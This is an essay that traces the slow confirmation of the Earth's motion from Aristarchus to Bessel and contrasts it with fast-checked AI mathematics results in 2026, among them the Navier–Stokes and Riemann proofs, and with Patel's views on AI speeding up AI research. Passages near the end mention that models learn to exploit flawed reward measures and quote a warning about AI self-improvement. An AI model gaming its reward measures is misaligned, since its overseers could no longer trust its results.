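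Aristarchus may have had one reason, though. He had calculated that the Sun was between 6.3 and 7.2 times as wide as the Earth, and so had about 300 times its volume, and it might have seemed absurd for the larger body to circle the smaller. (The Sun is really 109 times as wide.) Intellectual Mathematics argues that the same reasoning would have led him to put the planets around the Sun too. That is plausible, but no surviving source says he did. If Carman is right, Patel's loop begins with a different theory from the one Copernicus published in 1543.

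### The case against a moving Earth

Copernicus explained the missing parallax as Aristarchus had, by putting the stars very far away. According to Opinionated History of Mathematics, Brahe calculated that they would have to be at least 700 times as far away as Saturn, and he could not believe in so much wasted space. At that distance a star would appear to shift by about one arcminute over the year, roughly the smallest movement he could hope to see. The star 61 Cygni is about a hundred times farther away than that.

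Brahe had a stronger objection, based on the sizes of the stars. To the naked eye a bright star seems to have a width, which observers put at up to 2 arcminutes. An object's true width is its distance multiplied by its apparent width in radians. A star with parallax p, also in radians, is 1/p AU away, so if its apparent width is α,

true width = α/p AU.

Even if Brahe could have overlooked a parallax of 1 arcminute, a star 2 arcminutes wide would have to be at least 2 AU across, the width of the Earth's orbit. The Sun is less than 0.01 AU across. In Brahe's system the Earth stood still, so the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be of moderate size.

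The telescope did not remove the problem. Graney explains in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) that stars looked like measurable disks in the small telescopes of the time. The disks were narrower than the stars appeared to the naked eye, but astronomers could now also detect smaller parallaxes, and they still found none. Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer in Bologna, measured the disks of 21 stars and described his method so that others could repeat it. He concluded that if Copernicus was right, the stars were at least about as large as the Earth's orbit (*Riccioli Measures the Stars*, 2010).

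The disks were an optical effect. Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so a lens 3 centimetres wide turns a point of light into a disk up to about 9 arcseconds across. A star the size of the Sun at the distance of 61 Cygni would be less than 0.003 arcseconds wide. Riccioli had no way to know that the disks were an optical effect, and he reasoned soundly from his measurements.

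Some Copernicans accepted the giant stars and attributed them to God. Philips Lansbergen, a Dutch astronomer, thought their size gave people an idea of God's infinity. In a passage quoted in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), Riccioli answered that even if nobody could refute this, it "cannot satisfy the more prudent men".

Riccioli's *Almagestum Novum* (1651) sets out 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. Graney shows that Riccioli rejected most of them on both sides and relied on a few that he thought nobody could answer, though later writers mocked him for counting arguments instead of weighing them. Besides the sizes of the stars, the most important concerned the Earth's daily rotation. Galileo had pointed out that people shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is moving steadily or standing still. Riccioli saw that this does not rule out detecting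 the Earth's rotation. The ground moves more slowly the farther it is from the equator, so a cannonball fired north should drift east. The top of a tower moves faster than its base, so a ball dropped from the top should land slightly to the east.

Both effects are real but very small. Physicists now name them after Gustave Coriolis. In 1679 Newton suggested that Robert Hooke look for the second by dropping a pistol ball 20 or 30 yards. In London, a ball dropped 30 yards lands about 2 millimetres to the east. Hooke tried and failed, and experiments of this kind continued into the early twentieth century. Riccioli thought gunners would already have noticed the first effect, because he believed the best of them could put a shot down the muzzle of an enemy's cannon.

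The Copernicans also had no working theory of motion. Galileo suggested that a falling stone really moves in a circle at constant speed and only seems to accelerate. Riccioli tested this by dropping balls from a tower while fellow Jesuits chanted musical notes in time with a pendulum. The balls accelerated far more than Galileo's idea allowed.

Riccioli was hardly free to decide for Copernicus, since the Church had banned Copernicus's book in 1616. That is a reason to distrust his verdict, but his arguments have to be judged on the physics. Opinionated History of Mathematics criticises Graney for concluding elsewhere that science supported a stationary Earth, because this overlooks Kepler's physical arguments against Brahe's system. One was that a heavy body is unlikely to circle a lighter one. Kepler's arguments were good reasons to prefer Copernicus, but they did not explain the disks of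 the stars.

Tao's example to Patel of progress by deletion was dropping the belief that objects naturally come to rest. This resolves Ptolemy's objection, because clouds and birds keep the motion they share with the ground. It does not resolve Riccioli's point about falling balls, which was correct and needed better experiments. Astronomers eventually gave up the assumption that the stars' disks were real, but they needed a new theory of light to explain why they saw disks.

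### From Hooke to Bessel

In 1669 Hooke built a telescope that pointed straight up through his roof. Timberlake (2012), in *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*, explains that Hooke chose the star gamma Draconis because it passes almost directly over London, and air hardly bends light from overhead. Hooke announced a parallax in 1674 based on four observations, but convinced few people. Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley repeated the work in 1725 with a better instrument. They found that the star moved in a yearly cycle, but three months out of step with the cycle that parallax would produce.

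Bradley eventually realised that light takes time to travel down a telescope. Meanwhile the Earth carries the telescope sideways, so the observer has to tilt it slightly forwards, as someone walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella. If the Earth moves at speed v and light at speed c, the angle of tilt θ for a star directly overhead is given by

tan θ = v/c.

This effect is the aberration of starlight. It depends on the direction of the Earth's motion, while parallax depends on the Earth's position. On a nearly circular orbit, the Earth moves at close to a right angle to the line between it and the Sun, which accounts for the three-month difference. Bradley's angle of 20.2 arcseconds implies that light travels 10,210 times as fast as the Earth. Since the Earth travels 2π AU in a year, light should take 1/(2π × 10,210) of a year to arrive from the Sun, or 8 minutes 12 seconds. The modern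 figure is 8 minutes 19 seconds.

Astronomers now had direct evidence of the Earth's orbital motion, 110 years before anyone measured a parallax. Aberration also explained why the earlier searches for parallax had been so confusing. It is equally large for near and distant stars, and it was much larger than the parallax of gamma Draconis, which Bradley showed was probably less than half an arcsecond.

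Bradley admitted that opponents of the Earth's motion could still object, because no parallax had appeared. In his letter to Edmond Halley, which *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) quotes, he wrote that they "have still room on that Account". They could also reject his explanation by denying that light takes time to travel. But Ole Rømer had already estimated its speed in 1676 from the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons, so they would have had to explain Rømer's observations another way too.

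Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838. He chose 61 Cygni because it moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. His telescope, a heliometer, had a main lens made of two halves that slid past each other. He could measure the angle between two stars by sliding the halves until the stars' images overlapped. He compared 61 Cygni with two fainter stars that appear near it in the sky. Aberration shifts stars that appear close together almost equally, so it cancelled out.

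Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reanalysed Bessel's data. He had measured his target star about 100 times against each of two comparison stars over a year, and calculated a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.020. The Gaia spacecraft has since measured 0.286. But Bessel's results differed between the two comparison stars, at 0.369 and 0.260. Reid and Menten think temperature affected his instrument more than he realised.

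His rival Wilhelm Struve had even more trouble. In 1837 Struve announced a tentative parallax of 0.125 arcseconds for Vega, which was very close to the true 0.130 only because his errors happened to cancel. His measurements along one direction gave 0.252 and those at right angles gave −0.225, though a negative parallax is impossible. After collecting more data, he discarded the right-angle measurements and published 0.261, twice the true value.

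According to Reid and Menten, Bessel had tried to find this star's parallax by 1812, but his instruments were not good enough. Once he began observing intensively with the heliometer, he needed only about a year, roughly the time needed to see a complete yearly cycle.

### How long the loop was

The table gives the number of years from each proposal to the main results that supported it. It uses 250 BC as a rough date for Aristarchus's book. A dash means the result did not test the proposal.

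| Result | Aristarchus (about 250 BC) | Copernicus (1543) | Kepler's first two laws (1609) | Kepler's third law (1619) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to Brahe's data | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Better tables (1627) | about 1,900 | 84 | 18 | – |
| Transit of Mercury (1631) | – | – | 22 | – |
| Newton's theory (1687) | about 1,900 | 144 | 78 | 68 |
| Aberration (1728) | about 2,000 | 185 | – | – |
| Parallax (1838) | about 2,100 | 295 | – | – |

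Kepler's laws did not take millennia to verify. He checked them against observations he already had, and the ellipse passed a public test within 22 years. His better tables are weak evidence that the Earth moves, since Brahe's system could have used the same orbits.

Verification took 2,000 years only if we count from Aristarchus to the detection of stellar parallax. Heath found no named Greek supporter of the theory after Seleucus, who defended it in about 150 BC. Nearly 1,700 years then passed before Copernicus's book, and counting that whole period as time spent verifying the idea is misleading.

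Astronomers also made up their minds long before 1838. Opinionated History of Mathematics lists eleven committed Copernicans by 1600, including Copernicus himself, and quotes Kepler's remark that by 1619 astronomers considered Ptolemy outmoded and were choosing between Copernicus and Brahe. A historian writing for the Vatican Observatory stresses that Copernicus offered an idea and that the evidence came more than a century later. By Timberlake's account, Newton's *Principia* left little doubt about the Earth's orbit, and *The History of Astrometry* (2012) credits Newton with removing the last doubt. On that view, verification took 144 years, from Copernicus's book to the *Principia*. Parallax mattered in 1838 largely because it gave astronomers the distance to a star.

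On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Nielsen how anyone could have known before the parallax measurements that Copernicus was right. In what he called a partial answer, Nielsen said that Newton had explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with one set of ideas, and that people find that kind of unity very convincing. This explains why people accepted Copernicus after Newton published in 1687, but Kepler had chosen Copernicus nearly a century earlier.

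### Lakatos, Prout and the trouble with hindsight

For a more general answer, Patel turns to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories built on the same core ideas. When a prediction fails, its supporters protect the core by changing less important assumptions. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) explains that a programme is theoretically progressive only if each new version predicts some unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if at least some of those predictions come true. *Cosmology and Convention* (2017) quotes Lakatos as saying that a degenerating programme gives "only post-hoc explanations" of chance discoveries or of facts that a rival predicted. According to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), Lakatos thought that all theories begin with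 evidence against them and that new programmes may need protection while they develop.

By Lakatos's standard, an astronomer could reasonably have preferred a moving Earth long before anyone measured a parallax. Kepler's programme successfully predicted Mercury's transit, and Brahe's followers could match that only by borrowing Kepler's orbits, which is close to what Lakatos meant by degeneration. Aberration fits the standard less well, because Bradley found it while looking for something else and explained it afterwards. Yet it was the best direct evidence for the Earth's motion until 1838. A defender of Lakatos could reply that Bradley's explanation also gave the right pattern for other stars.

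Patel's main example from Lakatos is William Prout's 1815 proposal that the elements are made of hydrogen, which meant their atomic weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many came close, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impurities, but no chemical purification changed the result. Some then suggested that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, but better measurements gave 35.46, which did not fit either. The explanation turned out to be isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Chlorine contains about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, and chemists could not separate them because they react in almost the same way.

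Patel says that isotopes took 85 years to discover, but Frederick Soddy introduced the idea in 1913, nearly a century after Prout's hypothesis. Prout was only partly right, because atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, the nuclei of hydrogen. The example still supports Patel's point better than Copernicus does, because more precise measurements of chlorine counted against a largely correct idea, and chemists could not have fixed this by measuring faster.

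Patel goes too far, however, when he says there was no reason in advance to prefer Prout's theory. In 1890 chemists knew fifteen elements from hydrogen to potassium, not counting oxygen, which sets the scale. Twelve of them have modern atomic weights within about 0.1 of a whole number. If the weights were random, a match this good would happen about once in a million times. Chemists therefore had good evidence that the pattern was not a coincidence, even though nobody could explain the exceptions.

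The main objection to Lakatos is that his standard works reliably only in hindsight. Nielsen illustrated this to Patel with two cases. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy. Nielsen saw no way to tell beforehand which proposal was right. He and Patel concluded that scientists have to pursue several research programmes at once.

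Lakatos did not say how long a programme should have to recover. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) objects that his rules can justify both abandoning a struggling programme and staying with it. It suggests using the rules to reconstruct the history of science, which avoids the objection but gives working scientists little guidance.

A current dispute in astronomy shows the difficulty. Galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain. Most astronomers infer that they contain unseen dark matter, while supporters of modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) propose different laws of motion or gravity. *Cosmology and Convention* concludes that current cosmology, which relies on dark matter, clearly fails Lakatos's standard for a progressive programme. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* finds that MOND cannot guide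 new research in the way Lakatos expected. His standard has therefore been used to criticise both sides, but it hasn't shown which one astronomers should pursue.

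## The claim that AI speeds discovery most where checking is fast

Copernicus's followers waited almost three centuries for someone to measure the stellar parallax his theory predicted. A computer can check the answers to some other questions in seconds, and many people expect AI to make its fastest discoveries on those questions. Jason Wei stated this idea most clearly in his 2025 essay on what he calls verifier's law.

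Wei notes that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means adding them again. Some take longer to check than to do, such as writing an essay full of dubious facts. According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

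Wei lists five conditions for a task of this kind: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the check is rarely wrong, and it can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them.

The law is hard to disprove, because one can always explain a failure by saying that the task was impossible to solve. But Wei does expect that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

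Factoring shows why the fifth condition matters so much. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, so it can quickly check a proposed factorization of a 600-digit number. But a wrong guess gives no hint of where to look next, and internet encryption has relied on the difficulty of factoring for decades.

Others have made the claim about science more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind this year's mathematics to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, because one can test whether a change improves an AI system.

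### How quick checks turn guesses into progress

Quick checks help first during training. A model makes several attempts at each of thousands of problems, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem pass. The average score is 0.25, so in a common version of the method each success counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

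Wei thinks this is the basic reason for his law. When a check is fast and reliable, developers can adjust the model many times, and each adjustment carries a lot of information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) describes mathematics as ideally suited to this training. It describes creative writing, philosophy and ethics as difficult for it, because right answers are hard to define in those fields.

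Quick checks also help after training, when someone wants the answer to one particular problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can look for the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones, and the method that finds it doesn't need to work on anything else.

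Selection on this scale needs a very reliable check. Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the check accepts all the right answers and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 99 of the 199 accepted answers, nearly half, are wrong.

Reliable checks also make long arguments possible. A model that gets each step of a proof right 99.9 per cent of the time has about one chance in 22,000 of completing a 10,000-step proof without a mistake. But if a proof checker catches each mistake as it happens, the model can retry that step, and it will need only about ten extra attempts in all.

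### Newton in 1687 and Darwin in 1859

The historical case for the claim is a puzzle Patel put to Tao: Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) came 172 years after Newton's *Principia* (1687), even though the *Principia* was harder. Patel took the puzzle from Edward Dolnick's book *The Clockwork Universe*. The biologist Thomas Huxley thought he was stupid not to have come up with Darwin's idea himself, and Patel remarked that nobody says this about the *Principia*. Patel said the Roman poet Lucretius had an idea like Darwin's in the first century BC but couldn't run an experiment that would make people pay attention.

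Patel saw the check against the Moon as Newton's advantage, and it was quick because other people had already measured the numbers he needed. But some of his theory's predictions took much longer to check. Edmond Halley used the theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, 71 years after the *Principia*. Darwin also relied on evidence that Newton's contemporaries did not have, including signs that the Earth is very old and specimens from around the world. Lucretius is a weak precedent for Darwin's theory, because he wrote that badly formed creatures had died out, not that one species develops into another.

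A more basic problem with the comparison is that the 172 years separate two proposals, while checking starts only after someone has proposed an idea. Slow checking can explain why biologists kept arguing after 1859. To explain why nobody published the theory a century earlier, it would have to have discouraged people from developing such ideas or stopped early versions from catching on. That may have happened, but comparing two theories isn't enough to show it.

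Tao had mentioned another explanation earlier in the conversation, which is that people assumed species never change because nobody sees them change in a lifetime. If so, Darwin's idea looks simple only to people who have already given up that assumption, which would also explain Huxley's annoyance.

Tao's direct reply was about persuasion. He praised Darwin's plain English and said that Darwin combined many scattered facts into one compelling account. Darwin could also argue that later biologists would find the missing transitional forms and the mechanism of inheritance, and they did. This helps explain why people accepted Darwin's theory despite its gaps, but it makes the dates more puzzling, since the book that was easier to read came second. Tao's point is more relevant to what happens after a theory is proposed, because if checking it takes decades, somebody has to persuade other scientists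 to begin.

### Mathematics from March to November 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of the claim, though its checks have not always been fast. In 1611 Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after several years the referees were only 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote out every step for proof-checking software, and finished in 2014. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key. The people who translated basic mathematics into Lean did this for today's models, much as Brahe did for Kepler by recording his observations.

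When Tao spoke to Patel in March 2026, AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems, and some 600 were still open. For about a month models had solved some of them without human help, but this stopped, even though Tao knew of three attempts to set leading models on every problem. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao based his estimate of a 1 or 2 per cent success rate on systematic studies, and he warned that people who saw only the successes would get the wrong impression.

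Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, let loose at night in mountains with walls of every height. They had cleared the low walls, but they couldn't grab a handhold partway up a higher one and continue from there. He expected the next big advance in the models to let them clear a few more.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI announced in May that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. It was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

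The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop, in a finite time, a singularity, which is a point where the equations break down. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution was "increasingly realistic". OpenAI's agents had one two days later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents proved a singularity can form, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years.

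Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on this problem, roughly the length of a million novels. OpenAI had also set agents on every other open Millennium problem and a few problems outside that list, and the whole effort used 300 billion tokens. Willison calculates that all 300 billion would have cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI used an internal model whose costs he did not know.

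Tao's warning about unreported failures still applies. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems that week and announced a solution to one. One in six is still far better than 1 or 2 per cent, and these problems are much harder.

In October OpenAI released several hundred more results at once. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results across 719 documents and complains of missing credit and of errors serious enough for a retraction. Williams puts the number of results at 706.

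### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s, is zero only where s has real part ½, apart from a well-understood set of values. If true, the hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that number would be wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

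A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker version, which shows only that the zeros stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through that proof. Nobody has yet done so for the proof of the full version, which is 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper.

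Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how mathematicians checked it. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
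4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. All this took about a day.

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI seems to have sped up the checking of ordinary written mathematics too, although a model's objection is less certain than a result from Lean.

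The Riemann hypothesis also shows that a proof can be quick to check but slow to find. The proof came 167 years after Riemann proposed the hypothesis and was confirmed in a day. Lean could reject a faulty proof at once, but it could not have guided the search for a correct one. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades on other grounds.

A successful check also doesn't always confirm the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is proved, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to confirm that the written proof is correct.

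### What the results show about speed

The Riemann announcement came exactly eight months after Patel's interview, sooner than experts had expected. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

This is strong evidence that AI can advance very quickly where checking is fast, but weaker evidence that fast checking was the cause. Mathematics also suits language models because it needs no laboratory and much of what mathematicians know is in writing. The companies also spent heavily on it.

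A comparison within mathematics avoids most of these complications, because the models, literature and funding are much the same throughout the field. Patel accepts that progress has favoured the parts that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Verifier's law would predict this pattern, but new theories may also be harder to find, however quickly anyone could check them.

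### How much people contributed

People took part in all the major results, but to very different degrees.

| Result | What people did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler equations (Alpöge and Buckmaster, September) | Worked with AI tools on an existing human approach, then reworked the arguments | Almost a year |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Chose the problem and passed ideas between teams of agents | 88 hours |
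| October release (OpenAI) | Gave a single prompt for most results | Not stated |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Guided the search repeatedly | Months |

The first two are the easiest to compare. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been studying singularities in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explains that they built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which small, rapid ripples grow until they take over the flow and then feed the next set of ripples. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, and the pair spent weeks putting them into an acceptable form.

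OpenAI's agents took about a hundredth of the time, using a newer model and far more computing power. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared their role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups.

OpenAI also started with a useful hint. It launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours, which it later traced to Alpöge and Buckmaster, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even without details, such a rumour suggests that a problem is within reach, and Willison wonders whether one could now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending on computing. Buckmaster questioned whether the model had learned from drafts that the pair had typed into OpenAI's products. OpenAI replied that nobody there had seen their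 work and that the proofs differ significantly, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped to improve its models.

The agents also seem to have partly overcome the weakness Tao described in March. They exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, so one agent could start from what another had found.

People mattered more to the Riemann proof. Alpöge says he began the search in a simpler setting and guided it towards one where two ideas might work together (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett quotes him in *After the heroes* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

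Tao told Patel in March that he could imagine smart people with extremely powerful AI tools solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and that fully autonomous attempts were the wrong approach. He was right about the Riemann hypothesis, though he expected it to take much longer. His forecast that people and AI together would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer" looks less likely to hold, since most of the October results needed one prompt each and OpenAI's researchers mostly relayed messages. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks the three results announced on 20 November by how well people have digested them, and puts the Riemann proof last.

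### Patel's change of mind

By November Patel had moved much closer to the optimists. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Patel thinks that AI models' skill at well-defined problems will matter more in AI research than it has in mathematics. He argues that models have become extremely good at such problems, where they combine persistence with an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In his view, this has limited value in mathematics because mathematicians want understanding more than a list of settled conjectures. AI companies, however, mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it.

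He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful before the design appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, a system that keeps trying them could find them without any new theory.

Patel also cites signs that this has begun. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

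On 24 November, Patel (2026) responded in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* to Cindy Wu, who denied that AI research is easy to verify. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat, and Wu considers this most of the work.

Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He added that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also worked for general text and images.

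The relativity test is of limited use. Texts from before 1700 contain nothing about electromagnetism, which led Einstein to special relativity. Examiners would also be grading the model against a theory they already know is right, so the test would measure whether the model can reach an accepted answer, not whether anyone could recognise a new one. Predicting unseen text is a better measure because nobody has to know the right theory in advance. But the model that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated planets predicted their positions almost perfectly without learning a single law of force, so accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has found the right theory.

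Wu also argued that progress depends on data that people have to build. Patel answered with a study he had helped fund, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. The study supports him on the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wu was also concerned about the tasks and scores for reinforcement learning, where a bad measure does more harm because the model learns to exploit it.

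Another reader, Jim, used AI in his own job and saw nothing like what Patel described, so he doubted that Patel used it in a real job. Patel largely agreed about today's systems. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He expects narrow progress in AI research to lead to broader abilities later, by making as much improvement in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

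### Two readings of the claim

The claim that AI will speed up science because checking is fast can mean two things. One is that AI advances fastest where checking is fast, which is Wei's law, and this year's mathematics supports it well. The other is that checking is fast across science as a whole. Wei doesn't claim this. He writes that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to propose, and that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

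Kepler's story is relevant only to whether checking is fast in science. The table applies Wei's five conditions to a Lean proof and to two questions from the history of astronomy.

| Condition | A proof in Lean | The third law, given the distances | Whether the Earth moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Yes | No, astronomers disagreed about what counted |
| Fast check | Usually | Yes | No, parallax took 295 years from Copernicus |
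| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliable check | Almost perfectly | Yes, for six planets | No, the false disks of stars misled Riccioli |
| Ranks near misses | No | Yes | No, Copernicus and Brahe predicted the same positions |

Kepler's third law even gives Wei's law some support. A computer would have caught the miscalculation that made Kepler reject the third law for almost ten weeks. It could not have helped in the same way with the Earth's motion, because the decisive observations did not exist.

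So someone can accept Wei's law and still expect much of science to move slowly. Patel's position in November is compatible with what he said in March about loops that last for decades. He now thinks AI research offers a way around them, because quick checks there could produce systems that learn as efficiently as people do and then work in every field. Such systems would make better use of scarce evidence, and might have worked out which stars to observe sooner than Bessel's predecessors did, but someone would still have had to build the heliometer and watch 61 Cygni for a year.

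## Judging which correct ideas matter

Lean would accept a proof that 1,234,567 is not a prime number (it is 127 × 9,721) just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians care only about the second, and Lean's check doesn't show why. A verification loop can therefore test two separate things about an idea, whether it is correct and whether it is worth building on. Tao points out in his *Math 2.0* slides that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof but may disagree about which mathematics is interesting or fruitful.

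As a teenager, the number theorist Frank Calegari wanted to know the value of the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, which is about 1.202. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that no fraction equals it exactly. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) writes that the proof has inspired him for more than 30 years, not because of its conclusion but because it hints at an unexplained link between two kinds of mathematics. A proof checker would confirm Apéry's conclusion but would not detect those hints.

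### The bit, the transformer and the number ten

In the March interview, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Patel asked Tao how anyone would spot the next idea as important as the bit, a unit of information, among millions of papers by AI. A Bell Labs paper introduced the bit in the 1940s, when engineers at the telephone company's research laboratory were writing many papers about sending signals down wires. The bit went on to matter in probability, computing and other fields.

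Tao would judge ideas by the test of time, since an idea's value depends on later use and on convention. One convention he mentioned is counting in tens. Another is that computers use bits, which have two possible values, when they could have used trits, which have three. A different design could also have worked well for language before the transformer did and become the standard.

The argument from convention is the weaker part. In 1948 Claude Shannon, who wrote the paper on the bit, measured the average information in a message's symbols as

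H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different symbols. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and logarithms to base 3 give it in trits. One trit is about 1.585 bits, so changing the unit multiplies every result by the same number and leaves Shannon's theorems intact. In the same way, writing numbers with place values works in any base, and the Babylonians used 60. Convention decided which version of each idea the world adopted, but the idea would have been worth about as much in another version. Someone in 1948 could have seen that Shannon's paper was important without guessing how many states a computer's switches would have.

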